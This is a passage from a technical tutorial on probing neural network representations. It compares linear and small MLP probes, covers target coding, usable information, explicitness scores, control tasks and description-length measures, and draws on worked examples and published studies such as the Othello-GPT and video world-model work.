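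Interchangeable components set a less obvious limit. Suppose we add two sine waves whose frequencies f₁ and f₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, and treat their phases and amplitudes the same way. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the signal unchanged. The latents can at best determine the pair of frequencies, and f₁ is equally likely to be either of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is (f₁ + f₂)/2. Its variance is half the variance of f₁, so

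R² ≤ 1/2

With K interchangeable components, the limit is 1/K. The usual solution is to sort the targets and train the probe to predict the lower and the higher frequency, which the signal determines.

Sharma and colleagues mixed two sine waves with weights a and 1 − a, and their linear probes recovered a with an R² of at least 0.93. By the same reasoning, no probe could have scored above 0 if the components had been interchangeable and a had been distributed symmetrically around one half. The components must have differed in some consistent way. Perhaps they were ordered by frequency, or the first wave always had the larger weight.

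### Speed and direction in video networks

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, tested two codings of the same motion on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, frozen networks trained on video. They made 392 short videos of a ball rolling in a straight line, covering 8 directions and 7 speeds, with 7 starting positions for each combination. At every layer, they fitted linear probes for Cartesian targets (horizontal and vertical velocity) and polar targets (speed, and the sine and cosine of direction).

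With the Cartesian targets, velocity became readable about a third of the way through the network. With the polar targets, speed was readable from the earliest layers, and only direction became readable at the one-third point.

Our formulas for amplitude and phase explain why the Cartesian probes missed this. Horizontal velocity is speed times the cosine of direction, and that cosine averages zero over the eight directions, so a layer that contains only speed gives an R² of 0 for horizontal velocity. The speeds run from 1 to 7 metres per second in equal numbers, with a mean of 4 and a mean square of 20, so a layer that contains only direction has an expected R² of 4²/20 = 0.80. A high Cartesian score is therefore weak evidence that a layer encodes speed.

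Joseph and colleagues conclude that the polar description fits these networks better than the Cartesian one. The early layers support this. If those layers contained velocity only as a linear Cartesian pair, a linear probe for speed would score 0, as a linear probe for A does. The networks could get speed without first computing velocity, for example from how much the picture changes between frames.

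The probe for direction reached an R² of 0.97, but with only eight directions, that score cannot establish that the geometry is circular. If the network had a separate latent for each direction, a linear probe could predict the sine, the cosine and even the raw angle perfectly by giving each latent one weight per target.

Better evidence for a circle comes from individual units. Joseph and colleagues modelled each unit's activity as a constant plus a weighted cosine and sine of the direction. About a third of the way through the network, most units fitted this curve well, and their preferred directions covered the full 360 degrees. A unit that responded to just one of the eight directions would fit poorly, with an R² of 0.29. They found no such organisation in the first layer, and no circle for speed at any depth.

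Real networks can also store the same ring in many planes. Joseph and colleagues fitted a direction probe, removed from the latents the two dimensions it used, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. By this measure, direction took up 136 of the 1,024 dimensions in layer 8 of the large V-JEPA 2 network, and speed took up 28. Our two-latent model of phase explains why sine and cosine are the right targets, but it leaves out this repetition.

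### Black and white, mine and theirs

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on move lists from 20 million random legal Othello games, without showing it the board. They then trained probes on its latents to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, while the error of a two-layer MLP probe fell to 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe were wrong on at least a quarter of squares, so the MLP probe's low error depended on what the network had learned. Li and colleagues drew the natural conclusion that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

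The linear probes' error rate suggests that they recovered almost no information about colour. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47 per cent of the time, so about 47 per cent of squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every occupied square but picked colours at random would be wrong on about half of those, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes did only slightly better than that.

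In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black and white to the current player's discs and the opponent's. Linear probes then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 98.7 per cent an MLP probe reached with the old labels.

The reason is that colour depends on a product, as with amplitude and phase. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let q be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × q, where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the latents contain m and q, a linear probe for colour fails because the sign of the relationship between m and colour flips with every turn, and the two signs cancel over all positions. An MLP probe can learn the product, and Nanda, in *Actually,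 Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspects that the original nonlinear probes did this.

Nanda also tested the explanation more directly by training a linear probe for black and white only on positions where the same player was about to move. With q fixed this way, the probe was almost perfect. It still worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once Nanda flipped its predictions.

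In hindsight, the new labels suit the task better because the network has to predict legal moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network by probing only for the categories that people find natural. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

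If we can choose any function of a parameter as the target, we can nearly always find one that a linear probe predicts well, and then "linearly decodable" means very little. The codings in this section are justified independently of the probe's score, because phase is periodic, hertz and octaves are both standard scales, and the rules of Othello treat the two players alike. A coding found by searching for the highest R² needs a test on new data, and ideally on another network, before it counts as evidence about how the original network represents the parameter.

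## Why compare a linear probe with a small MLP probe?

After choosing a target coding, we still have to decide how powerful the probe may be. We want to learn about the network, but a probe with no limits mostly measures what the input contains, even though it misses the least information.

### What an unlimited probe would find

If a network always gives different waves different latents, one function can recover the wave from its latents and another can compute the frequency from the wave. A powerful enough probe with enough data can learn both steps, so it reaches the highest R² that the input allows. It would do so at every layer, and even on a network with random weights, if that network also gives different waves different latents.

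Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) developed this argument for BERT, a language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the latents reduces uncertainty about a property. Every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, so they recommend the best-performing probe, however large. But if BERT gives every sentence different latents, those latents hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about BERT.

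Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share latents. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design of chatbots. With random initial weights and standard training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same vector at the last position is zero. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. The theorem covers discrete text, so it gives no guarantee for waves, especially after pooling or rescaling.

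Information can be present in latents and still take a lot of computation to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts from latents by trying candidate words at each position and checking which one reproduced the observed vector. On the small network GPT-2, this recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order took about 65 minutes. Both methods need the network's weights and the vectors at every position, and no small probe performs such a search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the premise that each set of latents has one correct source text and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

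Even strong probes recover less information than the latents contain. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes for each language and kept the one that performed best on validation data. In six of eleven languages, BERT's latents still appeared to hold less information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did. Their theory rules this out, because BERT's latents determine the word, and they attribute the result to finite training data. They recommend that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information. A linear probe and a small MLP probe set two different limits on how complex that extraction can be.

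### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a definition. We first choose a family V of allowed predictors, each of which turns the latents h into a probability distribution for the parameter z. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average log loss that any member achieves:

H_V(z | h) = min over f in V of E[−log f(z | h)]

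H_V(z) is the same quantity when the predictors receive no latents. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, it becomes R² in disguise. Let each predictor output a bell curve with variance ½, centred on a weighted sum ẑ of the latents. Its log loss is (z − ẑ)² plus a constant, so the average loss is the mean squared error plus that constant. Without latents, the best centre is the mean of z, and the loss is Var(z) plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

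I_V(h → z) = Var(z) − MSE = R² × Var(z)

The same steps work for a family of MLPs with 64 hidden units, so the probe gap multiplied by Var(z) is the information that the MLP family can use and the linear family cannot.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. The ciphertext determines the plaintext, but a reader with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. For a linear probe, the usable information about the frequency of our waves rises from 0 in the raw samples to 0.993 × 1.69 = 1.68 in TabPFN's latents, which is almost all of the variance.

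Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating V-information from N examples. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the bound grows with the complexity of the family, so an MLP probe may need many more waves than a linear one for an equally reliable score.

V-information is also useful for measuring what a layer adds to a baseline. Suppose a parameter is the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance, and the baseline contains one while the latents contain the other. A linear probe on either the baseline or the latents alone has an R² of 0.5, so subtracting the scores gives 0, as if the latents added nothing. But a linear probe on both together has an R² of 1. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore compares a probe on the baseline and latents together with a probe on the baseline padded with zeros.

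A later definition, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), limits the observer's computing time and separates the structure the observer can find in that time from what still looks random. It describes a whole dataset, so it doesn't replace a score for one parameter.

### Why start with weighted sums?

We could limit a probe in many ways, for example by giving it only ten latents. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue for linear probes on the grounds that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. If we multiply the final latents by an invertible matrix and undo this in the output layer, every output stays the same. Conversely, they proved that under standard conditions, if two networks have identical output scores and the same number of final latents, those latents differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases.

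A parameter that counts as accessible in one of these networks should also count as accessible in the other. The family of probes should therefore stay the same under such maps, which rules out probes limited to ten chosen latents. Lee and Kondor also require that the family be closed under addition and scaling and have a finite number of coefficients. Only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet all these requirements, and linear probes are the degree-1 case.

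An MLP probe with 64 hidden units can also compute the same functions after a change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the map. The theorem doesn't cover it, because the sum of two such probes can need 128 units. A polynomial probe of degree 2 is a useful intermediate between the linear and MLP probes. On 192 latents it has 18,721 coefficients, while degree 3 needs 1.2 million. If the latents are A cos φ and A sin φ, a degree-2 probe recovers A² exactly and A with an R² of 0.98, while a linear probe has an R² of 0 for both. If a degree-2 probe closes most of the gap between the linear and MLP probes, we know that the linear probe lacked squares and products of latents.

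### What the gap estimates

Let m(h) be the mean of z over all inputs with latents h, which is the best possible prediction under squared error. For any probe g,

E[(z − g(h))²] = E[(z − m(h))²] + E[(m(h) − g(h))²]

There is no cross term because z − m(h) averages zero for every h. An ideal MLP probe has g = m, so only the first term remains. The best linear probe, L(h), has the same first term and adds the second. Dividing by Var(z) and subtracting gives

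ideal gap = E[(m(h) − L(h))²] / Var(z)

The ideal gap thus measures how far the best prediction departs from a weighted sum, averaged over the inputs.

The ideal gap can't exceed the ideal MLP R², so interpreting the gap requires knowing that score. If the MLP probe scores 1, a gap of 0.25 means that the linear probe misses a quarter of the recoverable variance. If the MLP probe scores 0.3, the same gap means that the linear probe misses five sixths of it.

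Real probes also have excess errors from limited data, limited size and imperfect training. Writing e_lin and e_mlp for the extra squared error of each probe above its ideal,

measured gap = ideal gap + (e_lin − e_mlp) / Var(z)

The measured gap in R² between the probes will be too small if the MLP probe is poorly trained, and too large if the linear probe is poorly fitted. Suppose the latents are Gaussian, the best linear R² is 0.90, and the remaining variance is noise, so the ideal gap is zero. Least squares without a penalty, fitted to 400 waves with 192 latents each, will score about 0.81 on new waves. If a well-regularised MLP probe reaches 0.90, the measured gap is 0.09, entirely because the linear probe had no ridge penalty.

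Even the ideal gap can be surprisingly small for a strongly curved code. Take a single latent h = z³, with z uniform between −1 and 1. The variance of z is 1/3, the variance of h is 1/7, and their covariance is E[z⁴] = 1/5. The linear R² is

(1/5)² / (1/3 × 1/7) = 21/25 = 0.84

The cube root of the latent recovers z exactly, so an ideal MLP probe has an R² of 1, only 0.16 higher than the linear probe's. But the latent hardly changes when z is near zero, and the linear probe predicts 0.175 when z is 0.5. If z represents frequency, rescaled so that −1 is 0.5 Hz and 1 is 5 Hz, the linear probe predicts 3.14 Hz for a 3.88 Hz wave, and its typical error is 0.52 Hz.

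The gap also depends on which inputs we use. With z between 0.5 and 1, the same latent gives a linear R² of 0.97 and a gap of 0.03, because this part of the cubic is nearly straight. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representations is well defined only for a particular network, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. A reported probe gap should specify these too.

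### Reading the two scores

| Linear probe | MLP probe | What we can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A weighted sum recovers the parameter on these inputs | How the latents vary with the parameter, and whether the network uses it |
| Low | High | The latents contain information about the parameter that a weighted sum misses in this target coding | Whether another coding would close the gap, and how much of the computing the MLP probe did |
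| Low | Low | These probes could not recover the parameter from this much data | Whether it is absent or only hard to extract |
| Any | Clearly below linear | The MLP probe is badly trained or overfitted | The size of the true gap |

Both probes can score high. *LatentVerse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that fits probes from linear models up to MLPs for this kind of comparison, and applies it to latents from heart recordings. For the PQ interval, a delay within each heartbeat that doctors read off an electrocardiogram, latents from electrocardiograms gave high R² even with simple probes. Latents from heart scans gave lower R². The electrocardiogram result supports linear decodability, but a small gap between the probes does not by itself establish a linear representation, as the z³ example suggests.

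When the MLP probe scores much higher than the linear probe, the gap is evidence of curvature or of products between latents, whether the code uses one latent or all of them. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* uses the same gap as we do but interprets a large one as a sign that information is entangled across latents. Being spread across latents isn't enough to cause a gap, because a linear probe can combine all 192 latents and fully recover a parameter that every latent carries in a different linear mixture. A gap can also appear when the code uses only one latent, as it does with z³.

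*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) warns against nonlinear probes because of a result with a similar explanation. After a linear procedure removed information about chemical composition from networks' latents for molecules, boosted decision trees still recovered average atomic mass with an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. The paper calls this misleading and relies on linear probes. But removing the linear signal only makes L(h) constant, and m(h) can still vary. If the trees reached those scores on held-out molecules, the latents still contained information about composition, and it would be a mistake to assume that the linear procedure had deleted it.

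A gap also means something different if the linear score doesn't come from a trained probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies a language model's own output layer to earlier latents and compares its accuracy with that of an MLP. On prompts asking for the country of a capital city, the output layer was right 28 per cent of the time and the MLP 100 per cent. A trained linear probe could have scored higher than the output layer, so the 72-point gap doesn't measure nonlinearity alone. The model answered only 60 per cent of these prompts correctly, so the MLP may have learned some of the answers from its own training.

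**Both probes can score low.** *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether CLIP, a network that matches images with text, keeps the spatial relation described in a sentence. At the last layer, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised the score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe on a simple list of the words in the sentence scored 0.359. The paper concludes, partly from further probes on individual words, that the relation is lost from the summary vector rather than hidden in a nonlinear code. The small improvement is evidence against a nonlinear code that a modest MLP could read, but it doesn't rule out one that is harder to decode, as the reconstruction of prompts by Nikolaou and colleagues shows.

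If the MLP probe scores clearly below the linear probe, the negative gap must come from how the MLP was fitted. Two ReLU units can copy any linear probe, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the best 64-unit MLP probe is never worse than the best linear probe. Poor fits happen easily when there are many inputs and few examples. On the word lists in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, which are long vectors made mostly of zeros, the MLP scored 0.218 and the linear probe scored 0.359. A negative gap is a reason to improve the MLP probe and measure again, not to round the gap up to zero and report linear decodability.

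### From two probes to a curve

Two probes give only two points, and the result depends on the size we chose for the MLP. Eastwood and colleagues instead train a series of probes with increasing capacities κ₁ to κ_T and plot their test losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_T. Their explicitness score summarises this loss-capacity curve. They first compute the area between the curve and the lowest loss ℓ_min that these latents allow, stopping at the probe t* that reaches it:

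area = Σ [½(ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ) − ℓ_min] × (κₜ − κₜ₋₁), summed from t = 2 to t*

They then divide by the area of a reference triangle:

E = 1 − area / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

ℓ_base is the loss from always guessing the mean, and ℓ_best is the lowest conceivable loss, usually 0. A score of 1 means that the smallest probe already does as well as any other. A score of 0 results when the loss falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best.

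Suppose there are only two probes, the loss is squared error, ℓ_best = 0, and the MLP probe does at least as well as the linear probe. Then the area is ½(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(κ₂ − κ₁), and the formula reduces to E = 1 − probe gap. For example, the z³ code has an explicitness of 0.84.

With more probes, the explicitness score can distinguish sets of latents that have the same gap in R² between the linear probe and the largest MLP. Suppose we train five probes at equally spaced capacities on each of two sets of latents, and on both sets the linear probe has an R² of 0.2 and the largest MLP an R² of 1, a gap of 0.8. If the smallest MLP already reaches 1 on the first set, that set's explicitness is 0.8. If only the largest MLP improves on the linear probe on the second set, that set's explicitness is −0.4.

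High explicitness (E), like a small gap between the linear and MLP probes, does not show that the latents contain information about the parameters. If every probe scores zero, the smallest is as good as the largest and E is 1. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report E with informativeness (I), which is 1 minus the lowest loss. If I and E are both 1 and the smallest probe is linear, the parameters are exact weighted sums of the latents. If there are also as many latents as parameters, the latents equal the true parameters up to an invertible linear map. With 192 latents and three parameters, the remaining directions in latent space could contain anything.

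The number of latents also affects the score. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors:

| Latents | Informativeness I | Explicitness E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

As the code grows from 10 latents to 500, informativeness hardly changes but explicitness rises from 0.72 to 0.93. The loss-capacity curves show that the gain comes mainly from the linear probe, which has one weight per latent and so has more weights on a larger code. Likewise, when two layers or networks differ in width, a smaller probe gap in the wider one may mean only that its linear probe had more weights.

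The ranking also depends on the type of probe. With MLP probes, raw pixels scored higher on explicitness than the latents of a variational autoencoder, 0.82 against 0.71. With random Fourier features, another kind of nonlinear probe, the order reversed, with 0.44 for pixels and 0.69 for the latents. Switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale for capacity also changes the scores, though Eastwood and colleagues found that it mostly preserved the ranking. They report a correlation of 0.96 between explicitness and performance on further tasks, against 0.47 for informativeness. But those tasks used linear probes to predict weighted sums and thresholds of the same seven factors, so a high correlation was likely.

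*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) uses V-information to define a simpler explicitness score, which for continuous parameters is the linear probe's R², averaged over the parameters. This score doesn't require choosing probe capacities, but it can't distinguish missing information from nonlinearly encoded information. The z³ code would score 0.84, and so would a linear code with enough noise to limit every probe to 0.84. In the paper's results on images of a robot arm, restricting each latent to ten values lowered the linear score from 0.72 to 0.63, while a random-forest score rose from 0.83 to 0.85. Reporting an MLP score alongside the linear score helps readers tell whether information is missing or encoded nonlinearly.

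### A fair comparison, step by step

The measured gap depends on the excess errors of both probes, so the aim is to minimize these errors and then measure the remaining uncertainty.

1. **Fix everything except the probe.** Save the latents once, from one layer and with one pooling method, and give both probes the same target coding and the same training, validation and test waves. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which probes networks trained on DNA, tests up to six ways of pooling with a linear and an MLP probe. It treats the best test score in that grid only as a measure of how sensitive the results are to these choices.

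2. **Tune the linear probe properly.** Cross-validate the ridge penalty over a wide range: *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* tries 20 values from 0.001 to 1,000,000. If the best value lies at the end of the range, extend it.

3. **Tune the MLP probe just as carefully.** Choose its width, weight penalty, learning rate and stopping time on validation waves, and include narrow, heavily penalised versions. A direct linear term helps too. In p̂ = w·h + v·σ(Wh + c) + b, we can start w at the ridge solution and v at zero, so that training begins from the linear probe and only has to learn a correction.

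4. **Use several random seeds.** An MLP probe's score varies with its starting weights, so train the chosen version with, say, ten seeds. Average the squared errors over seeds, and not the predictions. Averaged predictions form an ensemble, which usually scores higher than a single probe and would widen the gap.

5. **Put an interval on the difference.** For each test wave, subtract the MLP probe's squared error from the linear probe's. The mean of these differences, divided by the variance of the parameter in the test set, is the gap. Then resample the test waves with replacement a few thousand times, keeping each wave's two errors together, and take the middle 95 per cent of the resulting gaps.

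6. **Repeat with other training sets.** Resampling the test waves ignores the variation that comes from the training sample. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026), which uses linear and MLP probes to predict the effects of chemical compounds on cells, handles this on one of its datasets with five rounds of fivefold cross-validation that keep related compounds together.

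Step 5 matters most for small gaps. Suppose each R² has a standard error of 0.01 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across resamples, because the same waves are hard for both probes. The standard error of their difference is then 0.0045, so a gap of 0.02 is clearly above zero. If we treated the scores as independent, we would calculate a standard error of 0.014 and might dismiss the same gap as noise. The separate intervals for the two scores can therefore overlap even when their difference is clearly above zero.

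We can also test the procedure on artificial latents where the gap between the probes is known. For example, we can mix z³ with 191 independent noise signals through a random invertible matrix to get 192 latents. The ideal scores are then 0.84 for the linear probe and 1 for the MLP probe. Each probe's shortfall from its ideal score measures its excess error at that number of waves. If the MLP probe reaches only 0.9 here, a small gap on the real network may just mean that the MLP probe needs more data.

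## Can the probe itself produce the result?

A large gap between a linear and an MLP probe can arise in two ways. The network may have computed the parameter and encoded it nonlinearly, or the latents may be little more than a copy of the input, from which the MLP probe computed the parameter itself. For example, an MLP probe trained on the raw samples of enough of our sine waves can recover the amplitude, but a linear probe cannot, so the gap is close to 1 without any network.

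Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that even if a decoder can identify objects from activity in the retina, it doesn't follow that the retina recognises them.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the latents of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

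| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Much of the MLP's 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real tags could therefore come from memorising words. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, so it also memorised a good deal.

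Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the MLP much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. For parts of speech, training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, as did weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, at well-chosen strengths. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but did not reliably make them more selective. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech. Researchers usually choose such methods to improve accuracy on new data, but a tag memorised for a word is still correct when that word appears in new data, so improving accuracy there need not discourage memorising.

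Hewitt and Liang accepted that some information about sentence structure may need a nonlinear probe, which researchers can still tune for selectivity. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP reached 92.3 per cent accuracy and the simplest probe reached 89.0.

### Shuffled targets reveal leaks

The control task depends on words recurring. A probe memorises the tag of "dog" during training and can reuse it when "dog" appears in the test set. Frequencies drawn from a continuous range don't recur in this way. If we shuffle the frequencies among our waves, a probe can memorise the training set, but this doesn't help with new waves. Its held-out R² will be near zero, or negative if it overfits, whether it has 193 adjustable numbers or a million, so the control can't measure capacity here.

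This is easy to overlook because summaries of the method often leave out the recurrence. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a control task only as random labels assigned to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, assigns each test question one of four answers at random. It takes a selectivity above 25 points as evidence that probe capacity did not produce the result. But under cross-validation, the answers a probe memorises in training don't help it on the held-out questions, so even a very large probe would score about 25 per cent on the control.

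In regression, a shuffled-target control can raise the score of a probe that overfits. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permutes the targets and reports 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's error. This equals R² if the error is squared error and the control probe learns to predict the mean. But the least-squares probe with 192 latents and 400 waves has an R² of about −0.94 on unrelated targets. If its R² on the real targets were 0.5, the reported figure would be 1 − 0.5/1.94 = 0.74.

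Shuffled targets are still useful for finding leaks between training and test data, because a score clearly above zero suggests a fault in the procedure. The shuffle has to preserve whatever might leak. With 50 windows from each of 40 long waves, we should shuffle frequencies among the 40 waves, so that all windows of one wave share the same wrong value. The probe can then score well above zero if windows of one wave are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the windows one by one would hide this leak. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels in this way. On a task with two equally likely answers, its control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes were almost perfect.

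We can build a true control task when something in the data recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a latent vector from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at early positions, and positions recur across questions, so one of its controls gives each position a fixed random label. The rolling-ball videos of Joseph and colleagues would also allow such a control, because their eight directions recur. A probe that can assign an arbitrary number to each direction would score highly on it.

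### Controls for continuous parameters

The simplest substitute for the latents is the raw input. We fit the same two probes to it, with the same training waves, and the MLP's score shows how much of the parameter it can compute by itself. If it reaches an R² of 0.90 on raw samples and 0.92 on latents, we learn little about the network from the second score. We can also probe simple features computed from the input, such as the number of sign changes. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) does this for networks trained on brain recordings, by fitting the same classifier to the signal's power in five frequency bands.

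A network can make a parameter easier to decode even before training. Its random weights turn the input into many random nonlinear features, and with enough features a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. The untrained-network control measures this effect by fitting the same probes to the same architecture with random weights.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) tested whether linear probes could predict eleven chemical properties from the internal representations of a network that designs molecules. The probes predicted many of them well. As a control, they probed a randomly initialised network of the same design, and the scores were essentially as good on every property, with a difference of no more than 0.005 for drug-likeness. They attribute the scores to the architecture and the description of the atoms in the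 input. Their test with shuffled labels could not have revealed this, because the probes were using real information that did not come from training.

The result is often less extreme. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.793 for one trained network and 0.691 for untrained copies. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The untrained copies achieved about two thirds of the trained network's advantage over guessing.

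For a fair comparison, we should use several random initialisations and cross-validate the ridge penalty separately for each network. We also have to decide which weights to randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced only the layers above with an untrained network. A linear probe on that network tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly, compared with 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first trained layer. Both networks had the trained word vectors, so the difference concerns only what ELMo learned about context. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes controls that preserve one property of the trained weights and randomise everything else.

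The untrained-network control is most informative when it is run with both linear and MLP probes. Suppose an MLP probe for frequency scores 0.97 on both the trained and untrained networks, while a linear probe scores 0.95 on the trained network and 0.60 on the untrained one. Training then had little effect on how well the MLP probe could recover the frequency, but it made the frequency much easier to decode linearly.

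**Learning curves** give further evidence of how difficult a mapping the probe has to learn. We fit the probe on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 waves and plot the held-out R². If frequency is an exact weighted sum of 192 latents, 193 waves are generally enough to determine the linear probe exactly. A probe that must compute the frequency from something close to the raw wave will usually need many more. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging, until the researchers reduced the probe's training data.

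**Random functions of the input** come closest to the original control task, because they give random targets that carry over to new waves. We could pass each wave through a small network with random weights and use the output as the target. A simpler version allows an exact calculation. Suppose the latents contain only the frequency, rescaled to a number u between −1 and 1, and the random targets are

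t = cos(πku + d)

where k is the number of full cycles over the frequency range and d is a random shift. Averaged over d, the best linear probe has

R² = 3 / (π²k²)

The linear probe's R² is 0.30 for control targets with one cycle and 0.08 for those with two. A well-trained MLP probe with 64 hidden units can fit both almost perfectly. Selectivity is the R² for u minus the R² for the control target. Both probes recover u with an R² of 1, so selectivity for one-cycle targets is 0.70 for the linear probe and about 0 for the MLP.

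The example also shows two limits of selectivity. The linear probe's selectivity rises to 0.92 if we switch to two-cycle targets with the same probe and latents, so scores are comparable only for random functions of similar complexity. The MLP's selectivity is near zero even though it only had to copy u from the latents, so low selectivity shows only that the probe could have computed the parameter.

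### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a single number to measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. They imagine that Alice has the latents and the labels, Bob has only the latents, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Better predictions allow a shorter message, because sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label.

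Bob also needs the probe, and their online code avoids sending it:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels with a fixed code, which costs log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, starting from the same random seed, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block of labels.
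4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, with blocks that end at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 per cent and so on up to 100.

If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ)

where the sum covers all later labels yⱼ, and each probability comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. The code is short only if the probe predicts well after few examples, so L summarises the learning curve.

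Voita and Titov measured code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones only 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was always shorter for the real ones. Code length also distinguished trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of texts, randomising the layers above the word vectors lowered tagging accuracy only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

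The code was defined for class labels, but we can adapt it to a continuous parameter by having the probe output a bell curve around its prediction. If the curve has the right width, each value takes ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) fewer bits to encode than it would with a bell curve around the mean. This saves 1 bit per wave at an R² of 0.75 and 2 bits at 0.9375.

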